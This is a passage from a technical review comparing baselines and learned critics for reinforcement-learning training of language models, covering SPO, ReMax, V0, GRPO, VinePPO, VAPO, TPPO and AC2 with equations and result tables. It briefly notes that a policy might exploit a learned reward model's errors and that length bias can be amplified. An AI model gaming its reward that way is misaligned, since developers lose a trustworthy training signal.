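$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1 - r), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

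The factor $\rho$ reduces the weight of old results. It lies between 0.875 and 0.96, and it is lower when the policy has changed more since it last answered the prompt. Before training, the policy answers every prompt eight times to set the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If it gets two of the eight right, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 6 and the estimate is 0.25. A correct answer in training then has an advantage of +0.75. SPO updates the counts only after computing the advantage, because a baseline that already included the new reward would depend on the answer being evaluated. With $\rho = 0.875$, the counts become 2.75 and 5.25, and the estimate rises to 0.34.

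If the policy never changed, such a tracker with $\rho = 0.875$ would have the same long-run error as an average over 15 fresh answers, which is lower than the error from a group of eight. But the policy changes during training, and the estimate lags behind it. If the success rate on a prompt rises by 2 percentage points between visits, the estimate settles about 16 points too low. The tracker also works only if prompts recur, which suits a fixed set of mathematics problems but not live users, who seldom send the same request twice. Producing the starting values doubles the amount of sampling in a run that visits each prompt eight times, though Xu and Ding point out that developers can reuse those values in later runs with the same model and data.

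Xu and Ding tested the effect of removing these parts in smaller runs on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Removing the tracker severely reduced accuracy. Removing the starting values made early training unstable, and the model never fully caught up.

### The greedy answer

ReMax, from Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, gets its comparison from the policy itself. For each prompt the policy writes one answer by sampling as usual and another by always taking the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. The reward model scores both, and the advantage of the sampled answer is

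$$\hat{A} = R(y) - R(y_{\text{greedy}}).$$

Only the sampled answer enters the update. The greedy answer's score is a valid baseline because the greedy answer depends on the prompt and the weights but not on the tokens the policy sampled.

Li and colleagues designed ReMax for training on human preferences, where a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters can usually produce and score a reply within three seconds. In their tests, plain REINFORCE failed to improve the reward of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which they attributed to noise, but ReMax succeeded. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, ReMax had a win rate of 63.6% against PPO and used roughly half the memory. A learned critic was therefore unnecessary even on a subjective task with one training answer per prompt.

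The method still needs a second attempt at the prompt, so it doesn't help when a live environment allows only one. The greedy score can also differ from the expected score, because with right-or-wrong rewards it is always 0 or 1, whatever the policy's true success rate. The table compares baselines by average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise in the update. It assumes that the three kinds of prompt are equally common, and that the greedy answer is right on the easy prompt and wrong on the hard one.

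| Baseline | Success rate 0.9 | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average over all prompts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Greedy answer's score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Seven other answers | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Exact expected score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Using the greedy answer's score as a baseline works about as well as using a group of eight answers on prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, it works no better than having no baseline. The greedy score is more informative in the setting Li and colleagues designed it for, where reward models give graded scores.

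### Predicting the score from the prompt

A learned model can estimate the expected score before the policy writes anything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, built one that doesn't need retraining as the policy changes. It reads the new prompt $x$ together with a record $C_\pi$ of 256 other prompts and whether the current policy solved them, and predicts

$$V_0(x, C_\pi) \approx P(\text{correct} \mid x, C_\pi).$$

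When the policy improves, the developer replaces the record and leaves the model's weights alone.

V0 addresses the tracker's two problems, new prompts and outdated results. Zhang and colleagues tested how well it could predict which of two versions of a policy did better on a given question. V0 was correct 88% to 96% of the time, compared with only 37% to 43% for predictions based on success rates from the previous pass through the data. New prompts were harder. Given one that the policy usually solved and one that it usually failed, V0 ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. A conventional value model was correct 51% to 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

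Even if V0 ranks prompts correctly 70% of the time, many of its baselines could still be bad. It also makes no predictions after the prompt, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The V0 experiments used the predictions to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt and which of several models should answer a question, but did not test them as a training baseline.

A follow-up did, but with a safeguard. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, mix the prediction $V$ with the average reward $\bar{v}$ of a few fresh answers:

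$$b = w\,\bar{v} + (1 - w)V, \qquad w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + 1/k}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, rewards are +1 or −1, and $\Delta^2$ is the squared gap between $\bar{v}$ and $V$ minus $1/k$, or zero if that is negative. With four answers and a prediction of 0.5, two right and two wrong answers give an average of 0. Chance could easily explain that gap, so $w$ is zero and the baseline stays at 0.5. If all four are wrong, $w$ rises to 0.89 and the baseline falls to −0.83. V0.5 beat GRPO by more than 10% on six mathematics benchmarks. This method doesn't carry over to single answers, though, because the answer's own reward would move its baseline.

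*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) needs two answers per prompt for a similar reason. Its small predictor takes as input the policy's internal activity during an answer. That activity depends on the tokens sampled, so the method sets each answer's baseline using the activity from the other answer.

### A trained critic against a running mean

A full critic doesn't need to have seen a prompt before, but it takes much more compute than a running average. Venkatraman and colleagues used a critic to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, with one answer per prompt. The policy improved with an ordinary critic and reached a higher reward with a privileged critic that could read the correct answer. They didn't run a single-answer baseline that uses less compute, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critic was worth the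 extra compute.

Hou and colleagues did make that comparison, starting from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. One version used a trained critic, and another used the average of the eight most recent rewards on the same prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition-style problems.

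| Training | Answers per prompt | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| Running mean per prompt | 1 | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with the same clipping rule as the critic run | 8 | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Trained critic | 1 | 97.3 | 74.8 |

The model trained with a critic scored 17.5 points higher than the one trained with a running mean on one test and 19.5 points higher on the other. Most of that gap arose because training with the running mean barely improved the starting model, though Hou and colleagues call its performance decent. GRPO, which also has no critic, achieved about 80% of the critic's improvement and finished about 4 points behind it.

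The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the critic changed both the expected score for the prompt and how training divided credit within an answer. The critic run used a $\lambda$ just below 1, at a value that depended on the answer's length. As a result, the final reward had only about half of its full weight in the first token's advantage, and the rest came from the critic's later predictions.

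SPO's results show that a record of past rewards can work much better than this. Xu and Ding trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also with Python, and compared SPO on 2,048 prompts answered once with GRPO on 256 prompts answered eight times. Average accuracy over five competition benchmarks rose from 48.1% to 56.0% with SPO and to 55.7% with GRPO. When the model answered each problem 32 times and only the most common answer counted, SPO scored 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. In the GRPO run, the share of answers in groups with identical rewards grew from about 60% to more than 80%. GRPO still nearly matched SPO's average accuracy, which suggests that losing those answers did less damage than one would expect from their number.

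The two studies differ in too many ways to rank SPO against a critic. SPO starts with eight results per prompt, adjusts how quickly old results lose weight, and favors prompts that the policy solves about half the time. Hou and colleagues' running mean is a plain window that takes eight visits to a prompt to fill. Their training also updated the policy while rollouts were still in progress, which adds policy lag. They write that SPO does worse than their critic, but they report no SPO score. Together, the results support the narrower conclusion that training on single answers needs a good estimate of each prompt's expected score, and that a carefully built tracker can supply one on a fixed set of problems.

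### When the rewarded style changes during training

Live feedback is also difficult because people's preferences can change. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task whose instructions told the model to choose one style from a list. The rewarded style changed twice during training, from cute to *chuunibyou* (a Japanese term for the grandiose manner of a teenager who claims secret powers) and then to classical. The list offered academic, cute and chuunibyou in the first two phases, and classical replaced academic in the last.

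A judge model, GLM-4.7, gave each answer 0 or 1 for quality and 0 or 1 for matching the style favored at the time. The reward was the product of the two, so a well-written answer in the wrong style received a reward of 0. The critic and the policy both had to learn about each change in the favored style from these scores.

For comparison, Hou and colleagues trained another version whose baseline was the average of the 128 most recent rewards, this time across all prompts. Rewards fell in both versions after each change and later recovered, but they recovered faster with the critic and settled at a higher level. On a separate set of test prompts, the critic-trained model also dropped the old style quickly and took up the new one.

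Hou and colleagues attribute the slower recovery to old rewards in the window. If a policy has been earning 0.9 on average, the first answers in the newly favored style get an advantage of only +0.1, while those in the old style get −0.9. But at the batch size of 128 used in the mathematics runs, a single batch would replace the entire window, so old rewards could hardly explain a long delay. Another likely cause is that a running mean, unlike a critic, cannot change its prediction as soon as the style becomes apparent in the text, and so cannot direct credit to the words that set the style.

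The experiment supports using a critic rather than one simple average when preferences change suddenly. A single judge applying one rule at a time doesn't reproduce the behavior of real users, who disagree with one another, change their minds gradually and often leave no rating. The simulation also didn't include a group-based method such as GRPO, so it doesn't show whether GRPO would have adapted just as quickly. Hou and colleagues could have made that comparison by sampling several answers per prompt and scoring them all, because a model did the judging.

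## Mathematics and single-turn coding with checkable answers

Mathematics problems with known answers and self-contained programming exercises have none of the difficulties of live feedback, because the policy can attempt each one as often as the developer likes and the scoring rule never changes. People who say that group comparison is enough for such tasks could mean that a policy learns well without a critic, that a critic would not reduce the compute needed for training, or that a critic would not raise the final score. Strong evidence supports the first claim. The other two are weaker, because several methods that give separate credit to different parts of an answer have beaten GRPO, although ordinary critics often have not.

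### Why group comparison suits these tasks

Checking a final answer against an answer key takes very little compute compared with generating the answer, and the result is exact if the key is right. All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt and are checked the same way, so their scores are comparable. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats a mathematics question as a contextual bandit, a reinforcement learning problem in which the policy makes one decision and then gets a reward. The whole answer is that decision, so a single expected score per question is enough.

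*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) connects GRPO's gradient to U-statistics, estimates that average one formula over every pair (or larger subset) in a sample. The pairs are easy to see in RLOO. If $g_i$ is the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely, the update is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} A_i^{\text{RLOO}}\, g_i = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(g_i - g_j).$$

A pair of answers affects the policy only if one is correct and the other is wrong, in which case it pushes the policy towards the correct answer and away from the wrong one. A group of eight answers contains 16 such pairs if four are correct, and seven if only one is. One batch of answers therefore provides many comparisons without a second model.

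In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. That run still used a reward model. For R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, without human-written examples of reasoning. The reward came from rules that checked the final answer or ran the code, and also checked the format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because the policy might exploit the reward model's errors in a long run.

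R1 itself went through more stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later models, describes a GRPO stage with only rule-based rewards, followed by supervised training on about 800,000 examples, many of them the model's own best answers. A final GRPO stage added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists replications by other developers, which trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with GRPO and accuracy rewards on sets of 40,000 to 130,000 problems.

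These projects show that models can learn to reason without a critic, but not that a good critic would have been useless. DeepSeek tried using a value model to guide a search through partial solutions, but found the value model too hard to train for the search to keep improving the policy. However, choosing between continuations in a search demands more of a value model than providing a baseline does.

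### The value-gradient hypothesis

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so classical theory suggests it should work badly on long answers. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) proposes that GRPO works because the ordinary training step already carries some of the information a critic would provide.

Their argument concerns backpropagation, the procedure that works backward through a network to find how each internal quantity affected the result. The value gradient $\partial V/\partial s_t$ describes how a small change in the model's internal state at one point in the answer would alter $V(s_t)$, the expected reward that a critic predicts. Asadulaev and colleagues first imagine a model that produces continuous numbers with random noise added, instead of separate tokens. In such a model, backpropagation can run from the final reward to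 every earlier state, where it yields a signal $c_t = \partial R/\partial s_t$. On average, this signal equals the value gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid s_t] = \frac{\partial V(s_t)}{\partial s_t}.$$

A real language model chooses separate tokens, and backpropagation can't pass through a random choice. But language models have another route. Their attention mechanism lets each position read the internal states of earlier positions, so the training signal at a late token also reaches the computations behind early ones. For each token, Asadulaev and colleagues bound what this route misses by

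$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log M}},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next token (a measure of the model's uncertainty), $M$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is a constant. Pre-trained models are nearly certain about most tokens, so the missing part should usually be small.

If the hypothesis is right, the gain from reinforcement learning should be proportional to the strength of this signal multiplied by how much reward the model could gain by producing its better answers more often. The second factor is zero for a model that always fails or always succeeds. Asadulaev and colleagues tested this prediction by running GRPO for 10 to 30 updates on each of 20 versions of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, saved at different points in pre-training. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

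The experiment doesn't test the part of the hypothesis that matters for reasoning, because the model only had to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and a one-token answer has no earlier steps to credit. The reward was the probability the model gave to the correct token. The bound is also loosest where credit matters most, which is where the choice of token can make the answer right or wrong. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the square root is about 0.03 when the model gives one token a probability of 99.9% and another the rest, but 0.25 when two tokens are equally likely.

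PPO's updates also pass through the attention mechanism, so the hypothesis gives no reason to think that a critic is useless. A simpler explanation for GRPO's success is that its updates are correct on average, apart from the weighting of prompts, and that a pre-trained model solves enough problems from the start for a moderate number of samples to overcome the noise. This explanation also implies that better credit assignment could still reduce the number of samples needed.

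### Finer credit without a critic

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more accurate credit assignment helps by measuring the value of each step instead of predicting it. This is possible because a program can restart text from any point, which can rarely be done with a robot. After every reasoning step in a training answer, the policy finishes the answer nine times, and the average reward estimates the value at that point. If three of the nine continuations from before a step succeed and six of the nine from after it do, every token in that step gets an advantage of +0.33. The policy doesn't train on these continuations.

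VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both GSM8K and MATH, with both a 1.1-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model. The gap was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. VinePPO differed from PPO only in how it estimated values, so its improvement over PPO came from better estimates. Each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps with the larger model and 9 times fewer with the smaller one, which cut total time by factors of about 1.5 and 3, respectively.

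The comparison with GRPO is less informative about computational efficiency. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, but VinePPO also generated the extra continuations, about 90 for an answer with ten steps. The results show that VinePPO reaches higher accuracy than GRPO with the same number of training answers, but GRPO might do at least as well if it used the same computation on larger groups.

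Kazemnejad and colleagues also examined why PPO's critic did worse. They estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. On MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's accuracy gradually rose to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, the critic rated the best step highest about one time in five, which is the rate expected by chance. Its errors also grew as the answer went on, perhaps because openings resemble the training data more than later steps do.

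Yet the critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which usually indicates a well-trained critic. A critic can score this high by predicting which problems the policy will solve, even if it can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one. Such a critic is useful as a baseline, but GRPO already gets a baseline from its group of sampled answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so a critic has to identify the few that change it substantially.

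*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) is meant to assign finer credit without a critic or extra continuations. It keeps the group's advantage but applies it at each token to a weighted sum over that token and the ones before it, with the weight shrinking by a factor $\lambda$ per token of distance. In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy averaged over the training sets and five mathematics benchmarks was 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 42.9% to 45.1%. Training was less stable, and the policy moved further from its starting point.

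It is doubtful that these gains come from finding the important steps. Because every token in an answer has the same advantage $A$, adding up the terms (and ignoring clipping) gives a token with $n$ tokens still to come a total weight of

$$A\,\frac{1-\lambda^{\,n+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

The weight depends on the token's position, not on whether the token helped. At $\lambda = 0.99$, nearly all tokens in a long answer get the same weight, and only the last few hundred get less. A variant that instead reduces the weight of the first tokens did about as well. GRPO-λ also clips negative advantages at −0.1, which makes wrong answers count for less and may explain part of the difference.

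### Competition problems with a trained critic

ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) makes the best-known case for bringing the critic back. The paper describes changes to PPO for long reasoning and compares the result with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. All the runs started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training. The scores are average accuracy over 32 attempts at AIME 2024, the previous year's edition of the competition that Hou and colleagues used.

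| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the critic in advance | 11 |
| GRPO, from DeepSeek's own run | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO with one answer per prompt | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

VAPO ended training 10 points above DAPO and matched DAPO's score with 60% of the training steps. Three repeated runs all peaked at scores of 60 to 61. Training with a critic can also fail badly. With ordinary PPO, included in the same table, answers became very short and the model stopped reasoning before it answered.

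VAPO relies heavily on its critic's later predictions. It sets $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, where $l$ is the answer's length in tokens, so $\lambda$ is 0.998 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A token's advantage then depends mostly on how the critic's prediction changes over the next 500 to 1,000 tokens. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.95 shortened that range to about 20 tokens, and accuracy fell to 45%.

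Not all of the 10 points came from the critic. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, through an extra term in its objective. Without that term the score was 54, which is 4 points above DAPO, or about one problem in a set of 30. VAPO uses two techniques from DAPO as well, and still samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. Sampling one answer to each of 8,192 prompts instead lowered the score by 5 points, so repeated sampling helped even when a critic supplied the baseline. The count of training steps leaves out the compute used to run and update the critic.

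A later comparison on smaller models did not reproduce VAPO's lead. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on about 30,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics tests.

| Method | Critic | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 18.0 | 23.1 |
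| GRPO | No | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | Yes | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | Yes | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| TPPO | Yes | 41.6 | 45.9 |

Neither PPO nor VAPO beat GRPO. Training answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, which may have reduced VAPO's benefit, since ByteDance designed it for long reasoning. But TPPO, Wang and colleagues' own method, beat GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points under the same conditions.

TPPO changes what the critic puts out. Instead of making a new prediction at every token, TPPO's critic puts out an adjustment, adds it to a running total and converts the total into a probability of success. The design follows from Bayes' rule. If $V$ is the true probability that the answer will end correctly, each new token $a_t$ changes its log-odds, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, by

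$$\log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{correct})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}.$$

If the probability of success is 50% and the next token is three times as likely in correct answers as in wrong ones, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1 and the probability rises to 75%. A second such token raises it to 90%. TPPO's critic, like an ordinary one, learns only from final outcomes, so it needs no extra continuations or labels for individual steps.

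Wang and colleagues confirmed that ordinary critics follow an answer's progress poorly. They compared the critic's predictions with estimates from 128 continuations at each of nine points in an answer. PPO's critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In a separate test with a fixed policy, TPPO's critic got it right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. This two-point gain seems too small to explain TPPO's higher scores.

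More of the benefit may come from the overall level of the predictions. TPPO's critic always predicts a value between 0 and 1, so with $\lambda = 1$ a correct answer can't get a negative advantage. An ordinary critic can predict 1.1 and penalize a correct answer. Limiting an ordinary critic's predictions to between 0 and 1 helped PPO, but not as much as TPPO's running total did. TPPO is therefore evidence that a better critic can raise the final score, but not that credit assignment has been solved.

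### Long proofs and unfinished answers

All of these experiments used problems with a short final answer. Wen and colleagues instead used olympiad problems that require a proof, which no answer key can check. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded every proof from 0 to 7. A single attempt could run to 50,000 tokens, so sixteen full attempts at one problem could take 800,000. They designed their method, AC2 (Actor-Critic with Action Chunking), to avoid finishing most of these attempts.

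AC2 keeps a store of complete earlier attempts. At each training step it takes some of them, cuts each at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens and has the policy continue from the cut 16 times. On problems where the critic has been accurate, each continuation stops after 10,000 new tokens, and the critic predicts the final grade from there. On other problems, the continuations run to the end and the judge grades them. In both cases the advantage of continuation $i$ is

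$$\hat{A}_i = v_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} v_j,$$

where $v_i$ is the critic's prediction or the judge's grade, on a scale from 0 to 1. AC2 is therefore still a group comparison. The critic replaces the final grade, not the group mean. This amounts to GAE with $\lambda = 0$, where each 10,000-token chunk is one action.

At $\lambda = 0$ the critic's errors directly affect what the policy learns, so AC2 applies a readiness test to each problem. The test has three conditions:

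- The critic's average error over all problems in the last five training steps is below 0.20.
- Its most recent error on this problem is below 0.18.
- The policy has produced at least one correct proof of it.

The error is the difference between the critic's prediction at the cut and the average result of the continuations. AC2 still finishes the continuations for a quarter of the problems that pass, to keep checking the critic against real grades. About 70% of sampled problems passed by step 200.

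AC2 uses the policy network as its critic, giving it a different prompt and having it write a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, much as Shan and colleagues' critic writes out its prediction. When the policy has already produced a proof worth at least six of the seven points, the prompt includes that proof as a reference solution. This makes the critic privileged, as in the work of Venkatraman and colleagues. The reference solution reduced the critic's error at all four points in training where Wen and colleagues measured it.

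They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 problems and tested it on the 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench. AC2 peaked at 20.57% of the available points (an average of 1.44 per proof) and GRPO at 18.50% (1.30 per proof). AC2 passed GRPO's peak after 90 training steps, while GRPO took 120 to reach it. AC2 also used 2.5 times fewer decoding operations, the arithmetic involved in generating the policy's text, to get there. A version of GRPO that started from stored partial proofs but finished every attempt scored well below AC2 for the same amount of decoding, so the stored starting points alone don't explain the saving.

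The saving in total compute is less certain, because the count of decoding operations leaves out the critic's predictions, the judge's grading and the weight updates. Within the AC2 run, decoding operations and GPU time had a correlation of 0.87, but Wen and colleagues ran their experiments on different numbers of GPUs and did not compare total GPU time between methods.

AC2 needed both the readiness test and long chunks. When Wen and colleagues removed the per-problem test and used the critic on every problem, the score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A matching run with the test reached 15.33%, when only 18% of its problems had passed. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.62% and fell to 13.57% by step 120, though that run also cut the stored attempts at different points.

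Even on problems that passed, the critic was far from exact. At step 80, its predictions at the cut were off by an average of 0.21, and its advantages had a correlation of only 0.39 with those from finished proofs. Finished proofs are a noisy measure, because each continuation could have ended differently, so the critic may have been better than this correlation suggests.

When Wen and colleagues counted only the best of 16 attempts at each problem, AC2 and GRPO leveled off at about the same score. The critic apparently helped the policy produce good proofs more often without greatly extending what it could prove at its best. Because its readiness test depends on earlier results, AC2 also has to return to the same problems several times, so it doesn't suit a stream of new ones.

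The subject of a task therefore does not reliably predict whether a critic will help. A word problem with a numerical answer and an olympiad proof are both mathematics, but another sample takes few tokens for the word problem and up to 50,000 for the proof. The proof also needs a judge model, so its reward is less exact. A critic whose estimate can replace the end of an attempt saves many more tokens when attempts are long.

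### Evidence from programming

Single-turn coding resembles short-answer mathematics in that a test suite can check each program quickly and the policy can write many programs for the same exercise. R1 was trained on such tasks with GRPO, so GRPO is sufficient for learning there too. There is little evidence on whether a critic would do better. *VAPO* says that its techniques also help with code but gives no figures. The experiments in *VinePPO*, *GRPO-λ* and *Trust the Critic More* covered only mathematics, and *GRPO-λ* says it is unknown whether its gains extend to coding.

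Wang and colleagues do report coding results. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on scientific programming problems and measured accuracy in percent on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting model | PPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 29.3 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| HumanEval | 94.7 | 93.5 | 96.5 |
| HumanEvalFix | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.9 | 57.6 | 73.1 |
| APPS Introductory | 69.1 | 72.3 | 80.8 |

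TPPO beat PPO on every benchmark, by an average of 7 points. But PPO is a weak baseline here because it lowered the model's scores on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, PPO's drop accounts for 4.3 points of TPPO's 15.5-point lead. The coding experiment did not include GRPO, so it shows that the critic's design matters for code but not that a critic works better than group comparison. GRPO did slightly better than PPO on average in the mathematics experiments, and if the same holds for code, TPPO's lead over GRPO would be smaller than its lead over PPO.

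## Subjective preferences and rubric scores

A reward model, or a judge model with a rubric, scores writing such as condolence letters and summaries, and two good answers seldom get exactly the same score. People who accept that group comparison is enough for mathematics often say that it fails for these tasks and that training needs a critic.

The best argument for using a critic with subjective rewards is that learned scores are noisy. InstructGPT's reward models matched annotators' choices about 70% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more often. A policy that already writes well also produces several decent answers to the same prompt, and their scores may differ by less than the reward model's error. Finally, a single score has to cover several qualities. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) gives examples in which a reward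 model scores a good and a bad answer similarly, or even ranks the bad one higher. A critic learns from thousands of such scores, so it looks like a better baseline than an average of four or eight.

Developers set the trade-off between qualities when they define the reward, so a critic can't help with it. Suppose a rubric gives accuracy 70% of the weight and tone 30%. An answer with full marks for accuracy and 0.2 for tone scores 0.76, and so does an answer with 0.7 for accuracy and 0.9 for tone. A group mean and a critic are both based on the total score, so neither favors one answer over the other. The other arguments for a critic, about noise and small differences, are stronger.

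### How normalization amplifies small differences

Suppose a judge scores four answers to one prompt at 0.71, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.71. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is about 0.007. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the answer that scored 0.01 above the mean gets an advantage of 1.41.

| Source of the advantage | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
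| GRPO | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Group mean without the division | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Critic that predicts 0.71 for the prompt, $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

GRPO gives scores of 0.71, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.71 the same advantages as scores of 0.71, 0.95, 0.47 and 0.71, although the best answer leads by 0.01 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. Whenever the scores in a group differ, the squares of the advantages average 1 (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). A near-tie therefore has as much influence on the policy as a clear win. If the scores came from a reward model trained on pairwise choices, a gap of 0.01 would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring answer only 50.25% of the time.

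How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Random errors cancel out over many prompts, so amplifying them mostly wastes samples. But a reward model may slightly favor longer replies, and this bias doesn't cancel because it always pushes in the same direction. When answers are nearly equal in quality, length decides which one scores highest, and the division gives that small bias the same weight as a real difference in quality.

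The table also shows that the missing critic doesn't cause the problem. Dr. GRPO and RLOO have no critic either, but they avoid the problem by leaving out the division. Without the division, however, the size of the advantages depends on the reward model's scale, which isn't fixed. If one model's scores are spread ten times as widely as another's, its raw advantages are ten times as large. Developers can correct for this without making near-ties count as much as clear wins by dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number.

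Normalizing advantages has a drawback, even with a critic. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. Qi and colleagues point out that true advantages should shrink towards zero as the policy approaches its best performance, so that training slows down by itself. The division keeps advantages large and increasingly amplifies estimation error. Subtracting the average can also reverse an update. If the average advantage is +0.1, an answer with an advantage of +0.05 gets a negative one, although it scored above the critic's estimate. In a controlled test on 1,460 mathematics problems, removing this normalization kept the advantages small and improved accuracy on problems outside the training set.

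In *VRPO*, Zhu and colleagues trained models with noisy scores on mathematics and science questions. They treated the most common of a model's own answers as correct instead of using the answer key, so many labels were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model started with an average accuracy of 22.4% over seven tests. GRPO lowered it to 14.4%, PPO with an ordinary critic lowered it to 20.6%, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 23.7%. The stronger Qwen3-8B started at 34.6%. GRPO raised it to 35.2% and Dr. GRPO to 36.6%, while PPO left it unchanged. Dr. GRPO removes the division by answer length as well as the division by the standard deviation, so the latter may not account for the whole difference from GRPO. Still, switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO gave both models higher accuracy than switching to PPO.

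### PPO and group methods on chat and summaries

The first large study comparing RLOO with PPO, from 2024, suggests that group comparison is suited to learning from preferences. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and to act as helpful assistants, and GPT-4 judged the results. When both methods learned from the same reward model, RLOO with four answers per prompt beat PPO by 10.3 points in win rate on summaries, and by 14.5 and 32.1 points on assistant replies with two different models. Lambert notes that RLOO's advantage estimate is closely related to GRPO's and that in practice the two methods differ mainly in their KL penalty and clipping, so the result is relevant to GRPO too.

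The 32-point gap is weak evidence about critics in general. PPO's replies in that run averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so PPO probably failed for reasons that better settings could have fixed. RLOO also learned from several answers per prompt. Another pair of runs in the same study isolates the critic better. Both used the plain policy gradient on single answers, one with a learned critic as a pure baseline ($\lambda = 1$) and the other with a running average of past rewards. The running average, a single number that ignores the prompt, did at least as well as the critic on all three tests, with win rates of 70.7%, 37.9% and 55.3%, compared with 70.4%, 36.4% and 52.3% for the critic.

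Later studies compared PPO with GRPO directly. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them on three chat benchmarks, using four models trained with each method and five answers per prompt for GRPO. PPO scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, mostly by small margins. GRPO had the largest lead, 27.2% to 19.6% on AlpacaEval with a Mistral model. *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) covered assistant replies, summaries and prompts for image generators, and reported the average score from a reward model or other automatic scorer.

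The table gives selected results, which are comparable only within a row. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to open-ended questions with answers from an older GPT-4.

| Study | Model | Measure | PPO | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Summaries, win rate (%) | 67.6 | – | 77.9 |
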